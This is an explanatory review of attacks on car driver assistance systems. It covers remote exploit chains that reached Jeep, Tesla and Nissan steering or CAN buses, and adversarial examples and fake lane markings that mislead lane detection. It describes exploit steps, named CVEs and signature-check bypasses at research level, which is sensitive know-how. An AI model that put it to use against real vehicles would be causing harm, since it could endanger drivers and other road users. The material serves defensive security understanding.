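# Security of vehicle autopilot systems: remote takeover of steering and attacks on lane detection

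## How does a driver assistance system steer, and where can an attacker intervene?

A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates a car while a human driver remains responsible. Its steering function, lane centering, turns the wheel continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane; Tesla calls its version Autosteer. Lane centering relies on cameras to find the lane and a network of small computers to carry steering commands to the steering motor. An attacker who controls one of those computers, or who changes what the cameras record, may be able to steer the car without touching the wheel.

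Engineers and regulators classify these systems by who must watch the road. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry standard, defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). At Level 2 the car both steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, gives lane centering combined with adaptive cruise control as an example. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area, as in a driverless taxi, and nobody on board has to watch the road. The level describes the feature in use, not the car. A driver who stops watching the road while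 a Level 2 system steers is still the driver.

Level 2 systems are now common. China's industry ministry put their penetration in passenger vehicles at 70.5% in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes carmakers launching hands-free versions of Level 2 while BMW and Mercedes-Benz pull back from Level 3, where the manufacturer is liable.

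### From camera image to steering motor

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of automated vehicles, divides the work of a driver assistance system into perception, planning and control. Perception interprets the sensor data, planning chooses a course, and control issues the commands. Each stage relies on data from the one before it, so an error in perception can affect how the vehicle steers.

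Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) traces this path through a Tesla Model S 75 with 2018 software. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reconstructed the path by reverse engineering unpublished Tesla code, so parts of the account are its best interpretation.

Steering starts with a 1280 by 960 pixel frame from a forward camera. The Autopilot computer, which runs Tesla's camera processing and issues the steering commands, drops a few rows of pixels at the frame's edges and compresses the brightness range to suit a neural network, a program trained on example images. Tesla used a single large network for many tasks, including lane detection. For lanes, the network produces a coarser picture of 416 by 640 values, each of which indicates how likely a lane line is at that spot. Conventional code then turns this picture into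 lines. It searches along a virtual grid, sets control points through which each line runs, discards probable false detections and determines the type of each lane.

The system then adds the lines to a virtual map of the car's surroundings. Another program, the controller, locates the car on that map and decides where it should go. Tencent Keen Security Lab did not examine the controller in detail, reasoning that anyone who can influence the sensor can change the trajectory anyway. According to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), lane centering systems usually set the desired path midway between the detected left and right lines, and a control loop calculates the steering angle that follows this path as closely as the car's motion and physical limits allow.

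The wheels turn toward that angle gradually. Sato and colleagues tested the lane centering in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, where the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step. Five such steps fit between two camera frames, so one wrong frame could shift the steering by at most 1.25°, and the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph (72 km/h), even if the software called for a turn of 90°. An attack through the camera therefore has to mislead the system over many frames in a row, while the car's sideways movement changes the view.

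A separate program in the Tesla's Autopilot computer translates the steering decision into a message. A coprocessor on the same board sends the message over the chassis network to the electric power steering unit, whose motor turns the wheels.

### The network inside the car

The Autopilot computer and the power steering unit are both electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each control a function such as steering, braking or the door locks. A modern car has dozens of them. The software stored in an ECU, called firmware, determines what the unit does. Manufacturers can protect firmware with code signing, a cryptographic check that the software comes unaltered from the manufacturer. An attacker who bypasses this check, or exploits a flaw in running software, may gain root access, which is full control of the computer's operating system. The attacker can then choose which messages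 the unit sends.

ECUs exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, which the supplier Bosch introduced in 1986. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, explains why impersonation is easy on this bus. Every unit receives every message. A message carries an identifier, which also sets its priority, but no field that names the sender. Normally only one ECU uses a given identifier, and receivers have no other way to tell who sent a message, so a unit that uses another's identifier passes for it. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting intrusions, adds that CAN has neither authentication nor encryption, so any ECU that joins the network can also read all its traffic. Manufacturers can build checks on top of the basic protocol, and Tesla had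 built several.

Most cars have more than one bus. A gateway is an ECU that passes messages between a car's networks and should also keep them apart; in the Tesla, the coprocessor next to the Autopilot computer worked much like one. For *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined a moderately priced sedan and learned from industry experts that carmakers had often split the buses for bandwidth and integration rather than security. In that sedan, an attacker who controlled any ECU on any bus, even the media player, could reprogram a bridging unit and reach all the other ECUs. In most cars at that time, steering was one of the last functions that worked without computer control. Lane centering changed that because it needs a steering unit that acts on messages.

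### Adversarial examples

An attacker can also target the camera end of the path with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a neural network give a wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, which Tencent Keen Security Lab reproduced in its report. An image-recognition network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers add a faint pattern of noise, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

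Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A unit in the network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, so every change increases the sum. With *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the sum can still change a lot because *n* is large. The Tesla's camera frame has more than 1.2 million pixels. Random noise of the same strength raises the sum about as often as it lowers it, so most of it cancels out.

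For a whole network the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the network's error larger. The pattern to add is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and *J* the function that measures the error. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

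Computing this gradient directly requires access to the network's internals, so the method is a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The attacker can estimate the gradient by trying many slightly different inputs, or train a substitute network and attack that, since adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another. In a test on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 40.9% of the adversarial examples computed on a different network. Tencent Keen Security Lab had to treat Tesla's network as a black box because part of it existed only as proprietary compiled code. Black-box attacks are more practical against cameras than against other sensors. Khan and colleagues find that they are largely confined to cameras, and that attacks on radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) tend to assume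 white-box knowledge.

An attacker can't edit individual pixels on a real road, so they have to use paint, stickers or other objects, and the effect has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. A fake-lane attack adds markings to a road so that the lane detector reports a lane that does not exist. Unlike the pixel changes in the panda picture, these markings could be seen by a driver who looked for them, but they only have to be inconspicuous enough not to cause alarm.

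### Two routes to the steering

An attacker can compromise a computer in the car and forge its commands. The false message enters near the end of the path, so the power steering unit acts on it even though the cameras and the neural network may be working perfectly. An attacker can also leave the software intact and change the scene in front of the camera. Every program then runs as designed, but on a false picture of the road, and code signing offers no protection because nobody has altered any code. Research on these two kinds of attack has developed largely separately. Serag and colleagues exclude attacks on a car's external sensors from their review, and the review by Khan and colleagues covers only perception.

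Access to a similar car helps with both kinds of attack. Checkoway and colleagues assume an attacker who has a car of the target's model and can reverse engineer it. Sato and colleagues assume one who buys or rents the victim's model and fully learns how its lane centering works, or who studies the code if the system is open source. Their attacker must also drive the target road beforehand with the system on to collect camera images of it.

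The two kinds of attack differ more in the skills they require. To break in, an attacker needs a reachable software flaw, a way from there to the bus that serves the steering, and knowledge of the message formats, which most manufacturers keep secret. The account by Serag and colleagues suggests that this secrecy is a modest obstacle, because researchers have worked out formats by observing the traffic, public datasets cover many models, and forged messages have given researchers control of brakes, acceleration and steering. Designing a change to the scene can require as much expertise in machine learning as a break-in requires in intrusion, but the materials are ordinary and the attacker can place them without access to the car.

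The earliest experiments on car networks required a physical connection to the vehicle, and critics objected that someone with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues thought the criticism fair and answered it by taking control of their sedan through a mechanic's diagnostic tool, a music CD, Bluetooth and a call to the car's cellular modem. The Bluetooth attack requires the attacker or a compromised phone to be near the car, while the cellular attack works over any distance. An attacker who alters a road must go there, but need not be there when the victim passes. A similar objection applies to this attack, since someone who can put markings on a road could also put an obstacle there. Unlike an obstacle, however, discreet markings would not affect human drivers.

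The routes differ most in how many cars each could reach. Checkoway and colleagues rated the potential scale of their cellular attack as "large" and the effort it required as medium to high. They rated an attack through the diagnostic tool as "viral" and low in effort, because one infected tool could infect other tools as well as the cars that mechanics connected to it. The manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of the model they tested in one year. These ratings, published in 2011, are the researchers' own judgments about a single model, and the researchers did not establish whether the attacks would work on other models.

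Altered lane markings affect only the cars that drive over them with a susceptible system engaged, and an attacker must alter the markings at each location separately. Khan and colleagues call physical-world attacks more accessible and scalable than attacks that aim lasers or radio transmitters at sensors, but that comparison does not include break-ins over a cellular network. Of the two routes, a remote break-in is therefore the one that could endanger many cars at once. Altered markings, however, can affect a car that has no network connection, and fixing a car's network security does not protect against them.

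In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab reported demonstrating two attacks on the steering of the Tesla Model S 75. Its researchers gained root access to the Autopilot computer and then steered the car with a gamepad. They also placed stickers on the ground that led a car under Autosteer towards the oncoming lane.

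## How did researchers take over a Tesla's steering remotely?

Tencent Keen Security Lab had worked on Tesla cars for about three years before it reported its gamepad experiment in 2019. In 2016 and again in 2017, the lab broke in through the car's web browser and moved from one computer to the next until it could send messages to the driving components. Two other researchers had remotely taken over a Jeep in 2015 but had trouble with its steering, for a reason that helps explain what the lab later did to the Tesla.

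### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had previously attacked a Ford and a Toyota, but only while physically connected to the cars' wiring. They had shown that CAN messages could turn the wheel in cars with features such as automatic parking. Toyota replied that it, like the rest of the industry, focused on preventing wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to show that wireless attacks were possible too. They compared the networks of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, whose head unit (the computer behind the radio and touchscreen) had a cellular connection and was connected to both of the car's CAN buses.

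The head unit ran a service that accepted commands from anyone who could reach it, and the researchers could reach it from anywhere in the United States through the mobile carrier's network. The chip this gave them control of could not send CAN messages, so they installed their own version of the firmware on a neighbouring chip that could.

Steering was harder to control because the genuine parking-assist unit kept sending its own messages alongside Miller and Valasek's forged ones, so the steering received contradictory commands. The Toyota's brake unit had acted on whichever message arrived more often, but the Jeep shut the parking function down when it detected a conflict. The researchers got round this by silencing the genuine unit with a diagnostic command of the kind mechanics use. Most ECUs ignore diagnostic commands above 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h), so the steering attack worked only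 at low speeds.

A magazine reporter drove the Jeep during a demonstration in July 2015. In his account, quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier on Security, 2015), the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed and the car slid into a ditch, but they could control the steering only in reverse. Fowler (2016) reported that a year later they made the same Jeep turn sharply at speed by sending false messages on its internal network that overrode the correct ones.

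The manufacturer had known about the open service for a year and a half when the magazine article appeared. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) submitted to the regulator, an outside firm found the flaw in a security test in January 2014. The company corrected newly built cars from July 2014 but did not release an update for older ones until July 2015, five days before the article. The regulator then asked for a formal safety recall. A company committee decided that the flaw was not legally a defect, but agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles as a precaution.

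The carrier blocked the long-distance route in its own network within days, but updating the software in the cars took much longer. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), owners had to install the update from a USB drive or have a dealer install it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) lists 537,305 repaired vehicles in the first report, from October 2015, and 1,134,759 of 1,416,709, or about 80%, by the following July. When the regulator closed its inquiry, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) listed 30 reports of thefts or malfunctions that owners linked to hacking. Twenty-six of them dated from after the article, and investigators confirmed none as hacking.

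### From the browser to the brakes, 2016

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab announced in *Car Hacking Research* (2016) that it had taken remote control of an unmodified Tesla Model S with the latest firmware, both parked and moving. According to Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016), the demonstration video showed the researchers braking a moving car, switching on its wipers and opening its trunk.

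The attack started in the web browser on the central touchscreen. Many cars had stored the details of a guest Wi-Fi network that Tesla offered at its body shops and charging stations, and would reconnect to it automatically. *Free-Fall* describes how Nie, Liu and Du imitated this network and redirected the browser to their own page. They believed the attack could also work over the cellular network if a driver followed a deceptive link or mistyped a web address.

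Tesla and the lab disagreed about how much the driver had to do for the attack to work. Tesla told Reuters that the attack worked only while the browser was in use and the car was near a malicious hotspot, and called the risk to customers "very low." According to an article on Zeus News, Tesla also maintained that the driver would have to join the hotspot and open the infected page by hand, which the researchers disputed. Either way, the Wi-Fi version was less remote than the Jeep attack, because someone had to put a hotspot near the car.

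The browser was years out of date, and once the page had loaded, two memory errors in the browser let the researchers run their code. The operating system limited the browser to a short list of actions, but its kernel, which enforces those limits, was also old and still had a flaw publicly catalogued in 2013. The researchers used that flaw to gain root access to the touchscreen computer.

The last barrier was the gateway, which passed only certain commands from the touchscreen to the driving components. The researchers replaced its firmware with their own. The gateway tested new firmware against a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. A checksum guards against accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. The modified firmware let the researchers send any message to any bus and block genuine messages, such as the car's speed.

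The attack the researchers published could make the car harder to steer and brake, but it did not turn the wheel. At low speed, they switched the electronic stability unit into a mode meant for reprogramming, and the car lost its power assistance for both steering and brakes.

The lab informed Tesla early in September, according to Help Net Security's *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars’ security*. Within ten days Tesla sent its cars an over-the-air update that repaired the browser and the kernel and introduced code signing for the firmware of the ECUs on the CAN bus. JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technical officer, thought code signing was the more important measure. "The browser vulnerability is not the real issue," he said in the article carried by Zeus News. He thought the real risk was that anyone who used any flaw to get deep enough into the car could rewrite the firmware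 of the driving components. Tesla had been working on code signing for months and brought it forward after receiving the lab's report.

Few carmakers were ready to do the same. Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, said in that article that they had resisted code signing partly because it would affect their suppliers, dealers, mechanics and makers of aftermarket tools. He said Tesla had more control over these groups. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek attacked had no code signing either. Miller thought the attack might still have been possible with it, but so much harder that they would probably not have tried.

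Most ECUs are too small to check code signatures easily, so Tesla gave the job to the gateway, a design choice that became important the following year. According to Nie and colleagues, the gateway first checks the signature of an updating program, which then checks the signature of each ECU's new firmware before installing it. An attacker who defeated the gateway's check could therefore reprogram every ECU behind it.

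### The 2017 chain, link by link

Within a year, Keen Security Lab had broken in again. In *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), it announced in July that it had bypassed code signing and could once more control ECUs remotely. A year later, Nie, Liu and colleagues published the details in *Over-the-Air* (2018) and added a new target, the Autopilot computer. To their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated a break-in to it before.

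The researchers again got in through the browser. Tesla had fixed the two errors from 2016 but kept the same old version of WebKit, the software that displays web pages, which still had other known errors. This time the researchers needed only one, a use-after-free error in the handling of vector graphics, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker can fill that memory with their own data, which the program then uses as if it were its own data. The researchers used this to read and change the browser's memory and then run their code. Tesla moved to a newer WebKit in early 2018.

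That code still had only the browser's few permissions, and the kernel was now much better protected. Tesla had installed a newer version and fixed almost all of its well-known flaws, so the researchers had to find one that nobody had reported. They found it in the driver for the Nvidia chip in the touchscreen computer. A driver is the part of a kernel that operates a piece of hardware. The confinement rules blocked the browser from almost every driver but had to allow access to this one. The flaw was listed as CVE-2017-6261 in the industry's catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities.

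The driver counted how many programs were using each block of memory, and under certain conditions it counted wrongly. An attacker could exploit the error to subtract one from a number of their choice in the kernel's memory. The researchers built on this until they could write anything anywhere in that memory, then switched off the confinement and gained root access. As in 2016, they now controlled the touchscreen computer but still had to get past the gateway.

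Nie and colleagues judged that the gateway's new signature check was cryptographically sound and did not try to break it. Instead, they looked at how the gateway handled files. When the gateway restarted, it ran any update program stored under one reserved name. The official procedure gave a file that name only after checking its signature. A separate file-transfer function checked no signatures but refused to assign the reserved name. However, this function and the underlying file system interpreted names slightly differently. The researchers supplied a name that the function did not recognize as reserved, and the file system converted it into the reserved name. The gateway then ran their program without checking its signature. This bypass is recorded as CVE-2017-9983.

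After that, the researchers faced no further obstacle, because the ECUs themselves verified only a checksum. To show how much they controlled, they reprogrammed a Model X to perform their own version of a light and door show that Tesla had hidden in the car as a holiday joke. The show requires several ECUs to act in sync.

The Autopilot computer was harder to attack because it had few connections to the outside. One of them was its update service, a program that took commands from the touchscreen computer and ran with root privileges. The service required a password for its most powerful commands but carried out some others without one. Sending two of these in sequence made the service return a file from its own storage that contained the password. The researchers could then use the password to run any command on the Autopilot computer as root. The service should have refused the first two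 commands, because no ordinary program on the touchscreen computer needed to send them without authentication.

After the kernel flaw, the attack chain splits into two branches. One leads through the gateway to the ECUs on the CAN buses, and the other leads to the Autopilot computer. The published method uses the second branch, addressing the Autopilot computer directly from the touchscreen computer, so it does not depend on the gateway bypass. Code signing was relevant only to the first branch, because a signature check on new firmware does not prevent a genuine Tesla service from executing an attacker's commands.

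The researchers do not describe running the complete attack, from the browser to the Autopilot computer, on a single build. They list build 17.24.28 for their tests of the touchscreen and gateway flaws, on a Model S and a Model X, and the earlier build 17.17.4 for their test of the Autopilot flaw, on a Model X. They say their tests succeeded on both builds. According to Keen Security Lab, Tesla confirmed all the flaws the lab reported and fixed them over the air in July 2017. Owners needed version 8.1 (17.26.0) or later for the fixes, and most active cars had received them by the time of the announcement.

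### Why root access was not enough

The 2018 paper went no further than root access to the Autopilot computer. The lab then asked whether an attacker with that access could drive the car. For the 2019 report, it used a Model S 75 with a later version of the Autopilot hardware and software version 2018.6.1. The Autopilot computer normally issues the steering commands, but when the researchers simply sent their own steering message from it, the car did not respond.

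Tencent Keen Security Lab describes several obstacles to controlling the steering. The Autopilot computer had no direct connection to the chassis network. Its steering messages had to pass through the coprocessor, a separate safety chip with its own firmware, and root access to the main processor did not give control of this chip. Each steering message also carried a timestamp and a counter that rose by one each time, so a copied or inserted message would be out of sequence. The Autopilot computer also shared a second, private bus with the safety chip, which the researchers thought was a redundant channel or perhaps a security measure. They do not explain how the car used it, but a second channel normally serves for comparison. If so, a message forged on only one channel would have no match on the other.

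Anyone forging steering messages would also have faced the same problem Miller and Valasek met in the Jeep. The genuine program was still sending its own steering messages, so a forged message would have been an extra one that contradicted the genuine ones around it.

The lab left the genuine program in place and altered the messages it sent. While the program was running, the researchers inserted their own code at the step where it completes each steering message, and replaced the steering angle with one they chose. The message kept the program's timestamp and counter and left the computer by the usual route, and the safety chip forwarded it.

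The altered messages passed the checks because they were recent, in sequence and undamaged, and the checks could not verify that the angle came from the lane centering software. The car also had no conflicting messages to detect, because there was only one stream and the researchers were writing its contents. Even message authentication with a secret key would have accepted the altered angle if the same program had applied the key after the change.

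This method was better suited to high speeds than the one used in 2015 by Miller and Valasek, who had to silence the genuine sender with a diagnostic command that works only when the car is moving slowly. The Tesla researchers left the genuine sender working, so they did not need this command.

### The gamepad tests

To demonstrate that they could steer the car without anyone in it touching the wheel, the researchers connected a gamepad to a mobile device over Bluetooth. The mobile device translated the gamepad's movements into steering commands, which the altered program on the Autopilot computer fetched at regular intervals over 3G or Wi-Fi. The computer reported the current steering angle back so that the mobile device could calculate the next command.

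The result depended on what the car was doing at the time.

| State of the car | Steering control that the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Parked | Full control, without limitations |
| Just shifted from reverse to drive | Control at a speed of around 8 km/h |
| Adaptive cruise control on, at high speed | Full control, without limitations |
| Cruise control off | Control possible "by one chance" |

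These differences suggest that the car applied some limits of its own. Tesla designed the steering message for automatic parking and for driving with cruise control, and the researchers' control was most reliable in situations where the car would normally receive such messages. After a shift from reverse to drive, the Autopilot computer seemed to treat the car as if it were parking automatically, which would explain why the researchers could steer at or slightly above walking pace with no assistance feature switched on.

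The cruise control result is the most serious, because it concerns a car at speed in a mode that drivers use for long stretches of road. The result without cruise control is much harder to assess, because "by one chance" could mean that the attack worked once or that it works only occasionally, and the researchers do not elaborate. On its website, Tencent Keen Security Lab stated the finding more strongly, saying it could control the steering even when the driver had not activated Autopilot. The parked and low-speed tests are enough to make that statement true, but they do not show that an attacker could steer a car at motorway speed while a person was driving it without assistance.

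The lab published a video but few measurements. It did not report what speed it meant by "high speed," how many attempts it made or how many failed, or the limits on how far or how fast the wheel could turn. It also did not say whether a driver with both hands on the wheel could hold it against the steering motor. The tests show that a compromised Autopilot computer could steer a moving car, but not how often such an attack would cause a crash.

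### Tesla's reply and the dates of the fixes

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response to the gamepad experiment alongside its results. Tesla said that it had fixed "the primary vulnerability" with a security update in 2017 and released another comprehensive security update in 2018, both before the lab reported the research to it. It also said that in all the years its cars had been on the road, it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research.

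The technical report's appendix contains the program the lab used to gain root access to the Autopilot computer. According to the appendix, the program's underlying flaw was exploitable in version 2018.6.1, and Tesla fixed it in 2018.24. The first two numbers of a Tesla version seem to stand for the year and the week, since 17.26.0 was released around the middle of 2017. If so, the flaw was still open in February 2018 and Tesla fixed it in about June.

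Both accounts can be correct. The 2017 update fixed the exploit chain that the lab had reported that summer, and the "comprehensive" update of 2018 may well be 2018.24, although Tesla did not name a version. Both updates came before the lab published its steering results in March 2019. But "fixed in 2017" does not apply to the step that the steering takeover depended on. A car with every update up to version 2018.6.1 still had a flaw that gave root access to the computer in charge of steering. The appendix also mentions build 17.17.4 as an alternative target for the same program, which suggests that the flaw already existed when the lab was working on its 2017 chain and that the July 2017 update did not fix it.

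The 2019 report does not document a complete break-in from outside the car on version 2018.6.1, the version on which the researchers turned the wheel, although it repeatedly calls the takeover remote and the gamepad did work over a wireless link. The program in the appendix communicates with the Autopilot computer from inside the car's own network, so an attacker must already control another computer there. For the 2017 builds, the lab had published a way to gain that control from outside, through the browser and the kernel. Tesla fixed those flaws in July 2017 and replaced the outdated browser software in early 2018, and the lab published no such route for version 2018.6.1. The researchers may have had an unpublished one, or they may have first gained access to the test car's network some other way.

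The evidence for a remote steering takeover comes from work on two different software versions. The 2017 work documents a remote route to the Autopilot computer, and the 2019 work shows that whoever controlled that computer could steer the car. A real attacker would have needed both to work on the same version. The lab had broken into Tesla's cars remotely two years in a row, though only the 2017 attack reached the Autopilot computer, so Tesla had reason to take the possibility seriously.

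Tesla's statement that it knew of no affected customer is consistent with everything the lab published. The statement would be more convincing if Tesla had explained how it would detect such an attack, because the altered steering messages passed all the car's checks and so would not have raised an alarm. In its reply, Tesla discussed only the flaws that let an attacker in. It did not say whether it had also changed the sending program or the safety chip so that the next person to gain root access could no longer choose the steering angle.

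## How exposed are production cars to remote takeover now?

Security researchers have broken into production cars every year since 2023, but they turned the steering wheel in only one of the cases described here, on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. On Teslas, researchers have sent messages of their choice over an internal network and gained root access to the Autopilot computer, but none of them repeated the 2019 steering takeover. Most of the other break-ins reached only the infotainment system, which runs the touchscreen, radio and phone connection.

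### Steering a Nissan Leaf over the internet

*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes an attack that starts close to the car and can then continue from anywhere. The team, from the Budapest security firm PCAutomotive, built a working copy of the car's electronics on a bench, using several of the Leaf's computers bought on eBay and more parts from a local junkyard.

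The researchers got in through the Bluetooth program that handles phone calls. It copied some of a phone's replies into a fixed amount of memory without checking their length, so an overlong reply overwrote adjacent memory and let the researchers run their own code. The program had root privileges, which gave them full control of the infotainment system. The Leaf accepted new Bluetooth devices only while the driver had a certain menu open, but it then completed the pairing without the driver's confirmation. The researchers suggested jamming Bluetooth signals to make a driver open that menu. According to TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*, the jamming makes the screen show a connection alert.

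The researchers kept their access after a restart by exploiting a flaw, catalogued in 2017, in how the infotainment chip checks its software at startup. The system could reach the internet through the car's cellular unit, and nothing filtered its DNS requests, the lookups that turn web addresses into numeric ones. The researchers sent their commands through these lookups, so they no longer had to be near the car.

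Two more barriers separated the researchers from the steering. A microcontroller handled the infotainment system's CAN traffic and sent only messages with approved identifiers, until they exploited a memory error in its firmware. The gateway filtered traffic to the car's other networks but let diagnostic messages through, even to the driver assistance and chassis networks. The researchers bought a diagnostic kit and recorded its traffic while trying its functions. One recorded command instructed the driver assistance unit to move the steering wheel. Others operated the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers and lights.

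The assistance unit itself carried out the attacker's command, which probably avoided the conflict between genuine and forged messages that had hampered the Jeep attack.

Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) and Electrek (2025) report that the wheel turned while the car was moving. The researchers' slides don't give the car's speed or how far the wheel turned. Speed matters because an ECU may ignore diagnostic commands unless the car is moving slowly, as in the Jeep. The demonstration shows that an attacker could steer a moving Leaf, but not whether this works at motorway speed. TechSpot claims that the attack also controlled the brakes, but the slides list no command for the brakes or the accelerator, and Centro reports that the researchers controlled neither.

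### Arbitrary messages inside a Tesla

The security company Synacktiv has attacked Teslas repeatedly at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on current products. Its March 2024 entry won $200,000 and a Model 3. Berard, Imbert and Dehors (2024), in *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors*, explain how they reached the car's internal network through its tyre pressure sensors.

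The sensors report over Bluetooth to an ECU that also manages phone keys and controls whether a driver can start the car. One type of sensor proves its identity with a digital certificate, which it sends in numbered parts. The ECU checked these numbers incorrectly, so a fake sensor could make the ECU write data outside the memory reserved for the certificate and then run the attacker's code. Tesla hadn't yet put this type of sensor into production, but the ECU already supported it, so the researchers only had to imitate one.

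The car also had to accept the fake sensor. It looks for new sensors after more than 90 seconds at 25 km/h or faster, in case the owner has changed the wheels. It accepts a new sensor if an existing one has gone missing. The researchers used one small radio board to connect to a real sensor before the car could, and a second to pose as the replacement. The attacker must stay within radio range of the moving car, but the driver doesn't have to do anything.

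Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official advisory for CVE-2025-2082, confirms that an attacker could send arbitrary messages to the vehicle's CAN bus. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and the attack's complexity as high. To demonstrate the flaw, the team sent a greeting to Tesla over the bus, and its slides show no attempt to steer. Forged steering messages would still have had to reach the chassis network and pass the car's checks, if the Model 3 resembles the 2018 Model S in this respect.

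Berard and colleagues found this attack much easier than their three earlier ones on Teslas. They said the infotainment system had good layered defences and recommended that other researchers start with small standalone ECUs instead. The ECU they attacked had none of the usual protections against memory errors, such as randomizing the memory layout or preventing data from being executed as code. They found the flaw only in the firmware for a recent version of the hardware, which they thought Tesla had used in the Model 3 since October 2023.

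A year earlier, Synacktiv had also sent arbitrary CAN messages by attacking the Model 3's gateway. According to VicOne's *Two Tesla Hacks Triumph at Pwn2Own Vancouver 2023*, that attack took less than two minutes and exploited a delay between the gateway checking something and using it, during which an attacker can swap the contents. In a separate entry at the 2023 contest, Synacktiv gained root access to the infotainment system, starting from Bluetooth.

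### The Autopilot computer on a workbench

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin gained root access to the computer that issues the steering commands, but they needed physical access to it. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of a talk at a hacker congress, describes how they extracted the computer's code and user data by voltage glitching, which briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to make it miscalculate. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on Hardware 4, the generation Tesla introduced in 2023.

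When the computer starts, a security processor loads a root certificate, on which all later signature checks depend, and compares it with a value fixed in the chip. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and lowered the voltage during the comparison. Too short a drop had no effect, and too long a drop reset the system. With the right timing, the processor sometimes accepted the false certificate, and after that it accepted software the researchers had signed.

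In tests on a single chip, the attack worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts. At about 33 attempts per second, that is roughly one success every six seconds. The attack was much the same as on the previous generation. The researchers had to unsolder more components, but they found no new protection against it.

Nobody can do this to a passing car, and the researchers did not use their access to control one. The keys they extracted included the one the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers, but each computer has its own. However, many cars run the same version of the software, so someone who extracts it from one computer can search it for flaws that work remotely on all of them.

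The work also helps with attacks on the cameras. Tesla encrypts the weights of its neural networks, but Kühnapfel and colleagues say an attacker can extract the key. They mention that this access could be used for research on adversarial attacks, crash investigations and checks on data privacy. A laboratory with the weights could calculate adversarial examples directly, whereas Tencent Keen Security Lab had to treat the network as a black box.

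### Break-ins that stopped at the infotainment system

In January 2024, Synacktiv also broke into a Tesla through its cellular connection, as described in *0-Click RCE on the Tesla Infotainment Through Cellular Network* (Berard and Dehors, 2024). The researchers set up their own base station, and the car's modem connected to it. A flaw in the modem let anyone on the car's internal network run commands on the modem as root. A firewall should have blocked outside access to this flaw, but it failed to load in about a quarter of the modem's starts. The researchers used the base station to make the car's connection tests fail, so the car kept restarting the modem until the firewall failed to load.

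From the modem, Berard and Dehors took over a program in the infotainment system and rerouted its network traffic so that their messages reached the gateway, which still filtered them. In the abstract of their talk, they say they could send legitimate CAN messages, such as those that open the doors and trunk. They do not report reaching the steering or brakes, which suggests, but does not prove, that Tesla's gateway filtered more strictly than the Leaf's. The attack worked over a shorter distance than the one on the Jeep because the false base station had to be within radio range of the car.

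The Tesla attack at Pwn2Own Automotive in January 2026 required even closer access. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Synacktiv combined two flaws to break into the infotainment system through USB, winning $35,000. *Tesla, Sony, and Alpine systems compromised on day one of Pwn2Own Automotive* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that the team gained root access. Neither source mentions steering. Contestants revealed 37 previously unknown flaws on the first day, but apart from the Tesla their targets were chargers and infotainment units from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony, so the total is little evidence of the risk to steering. The security consultancy NCC Group also needed physical access to the car when it gained root access to a Tesla's cellular unit, running firmware from 2025, through a USB port on the unit's casing.

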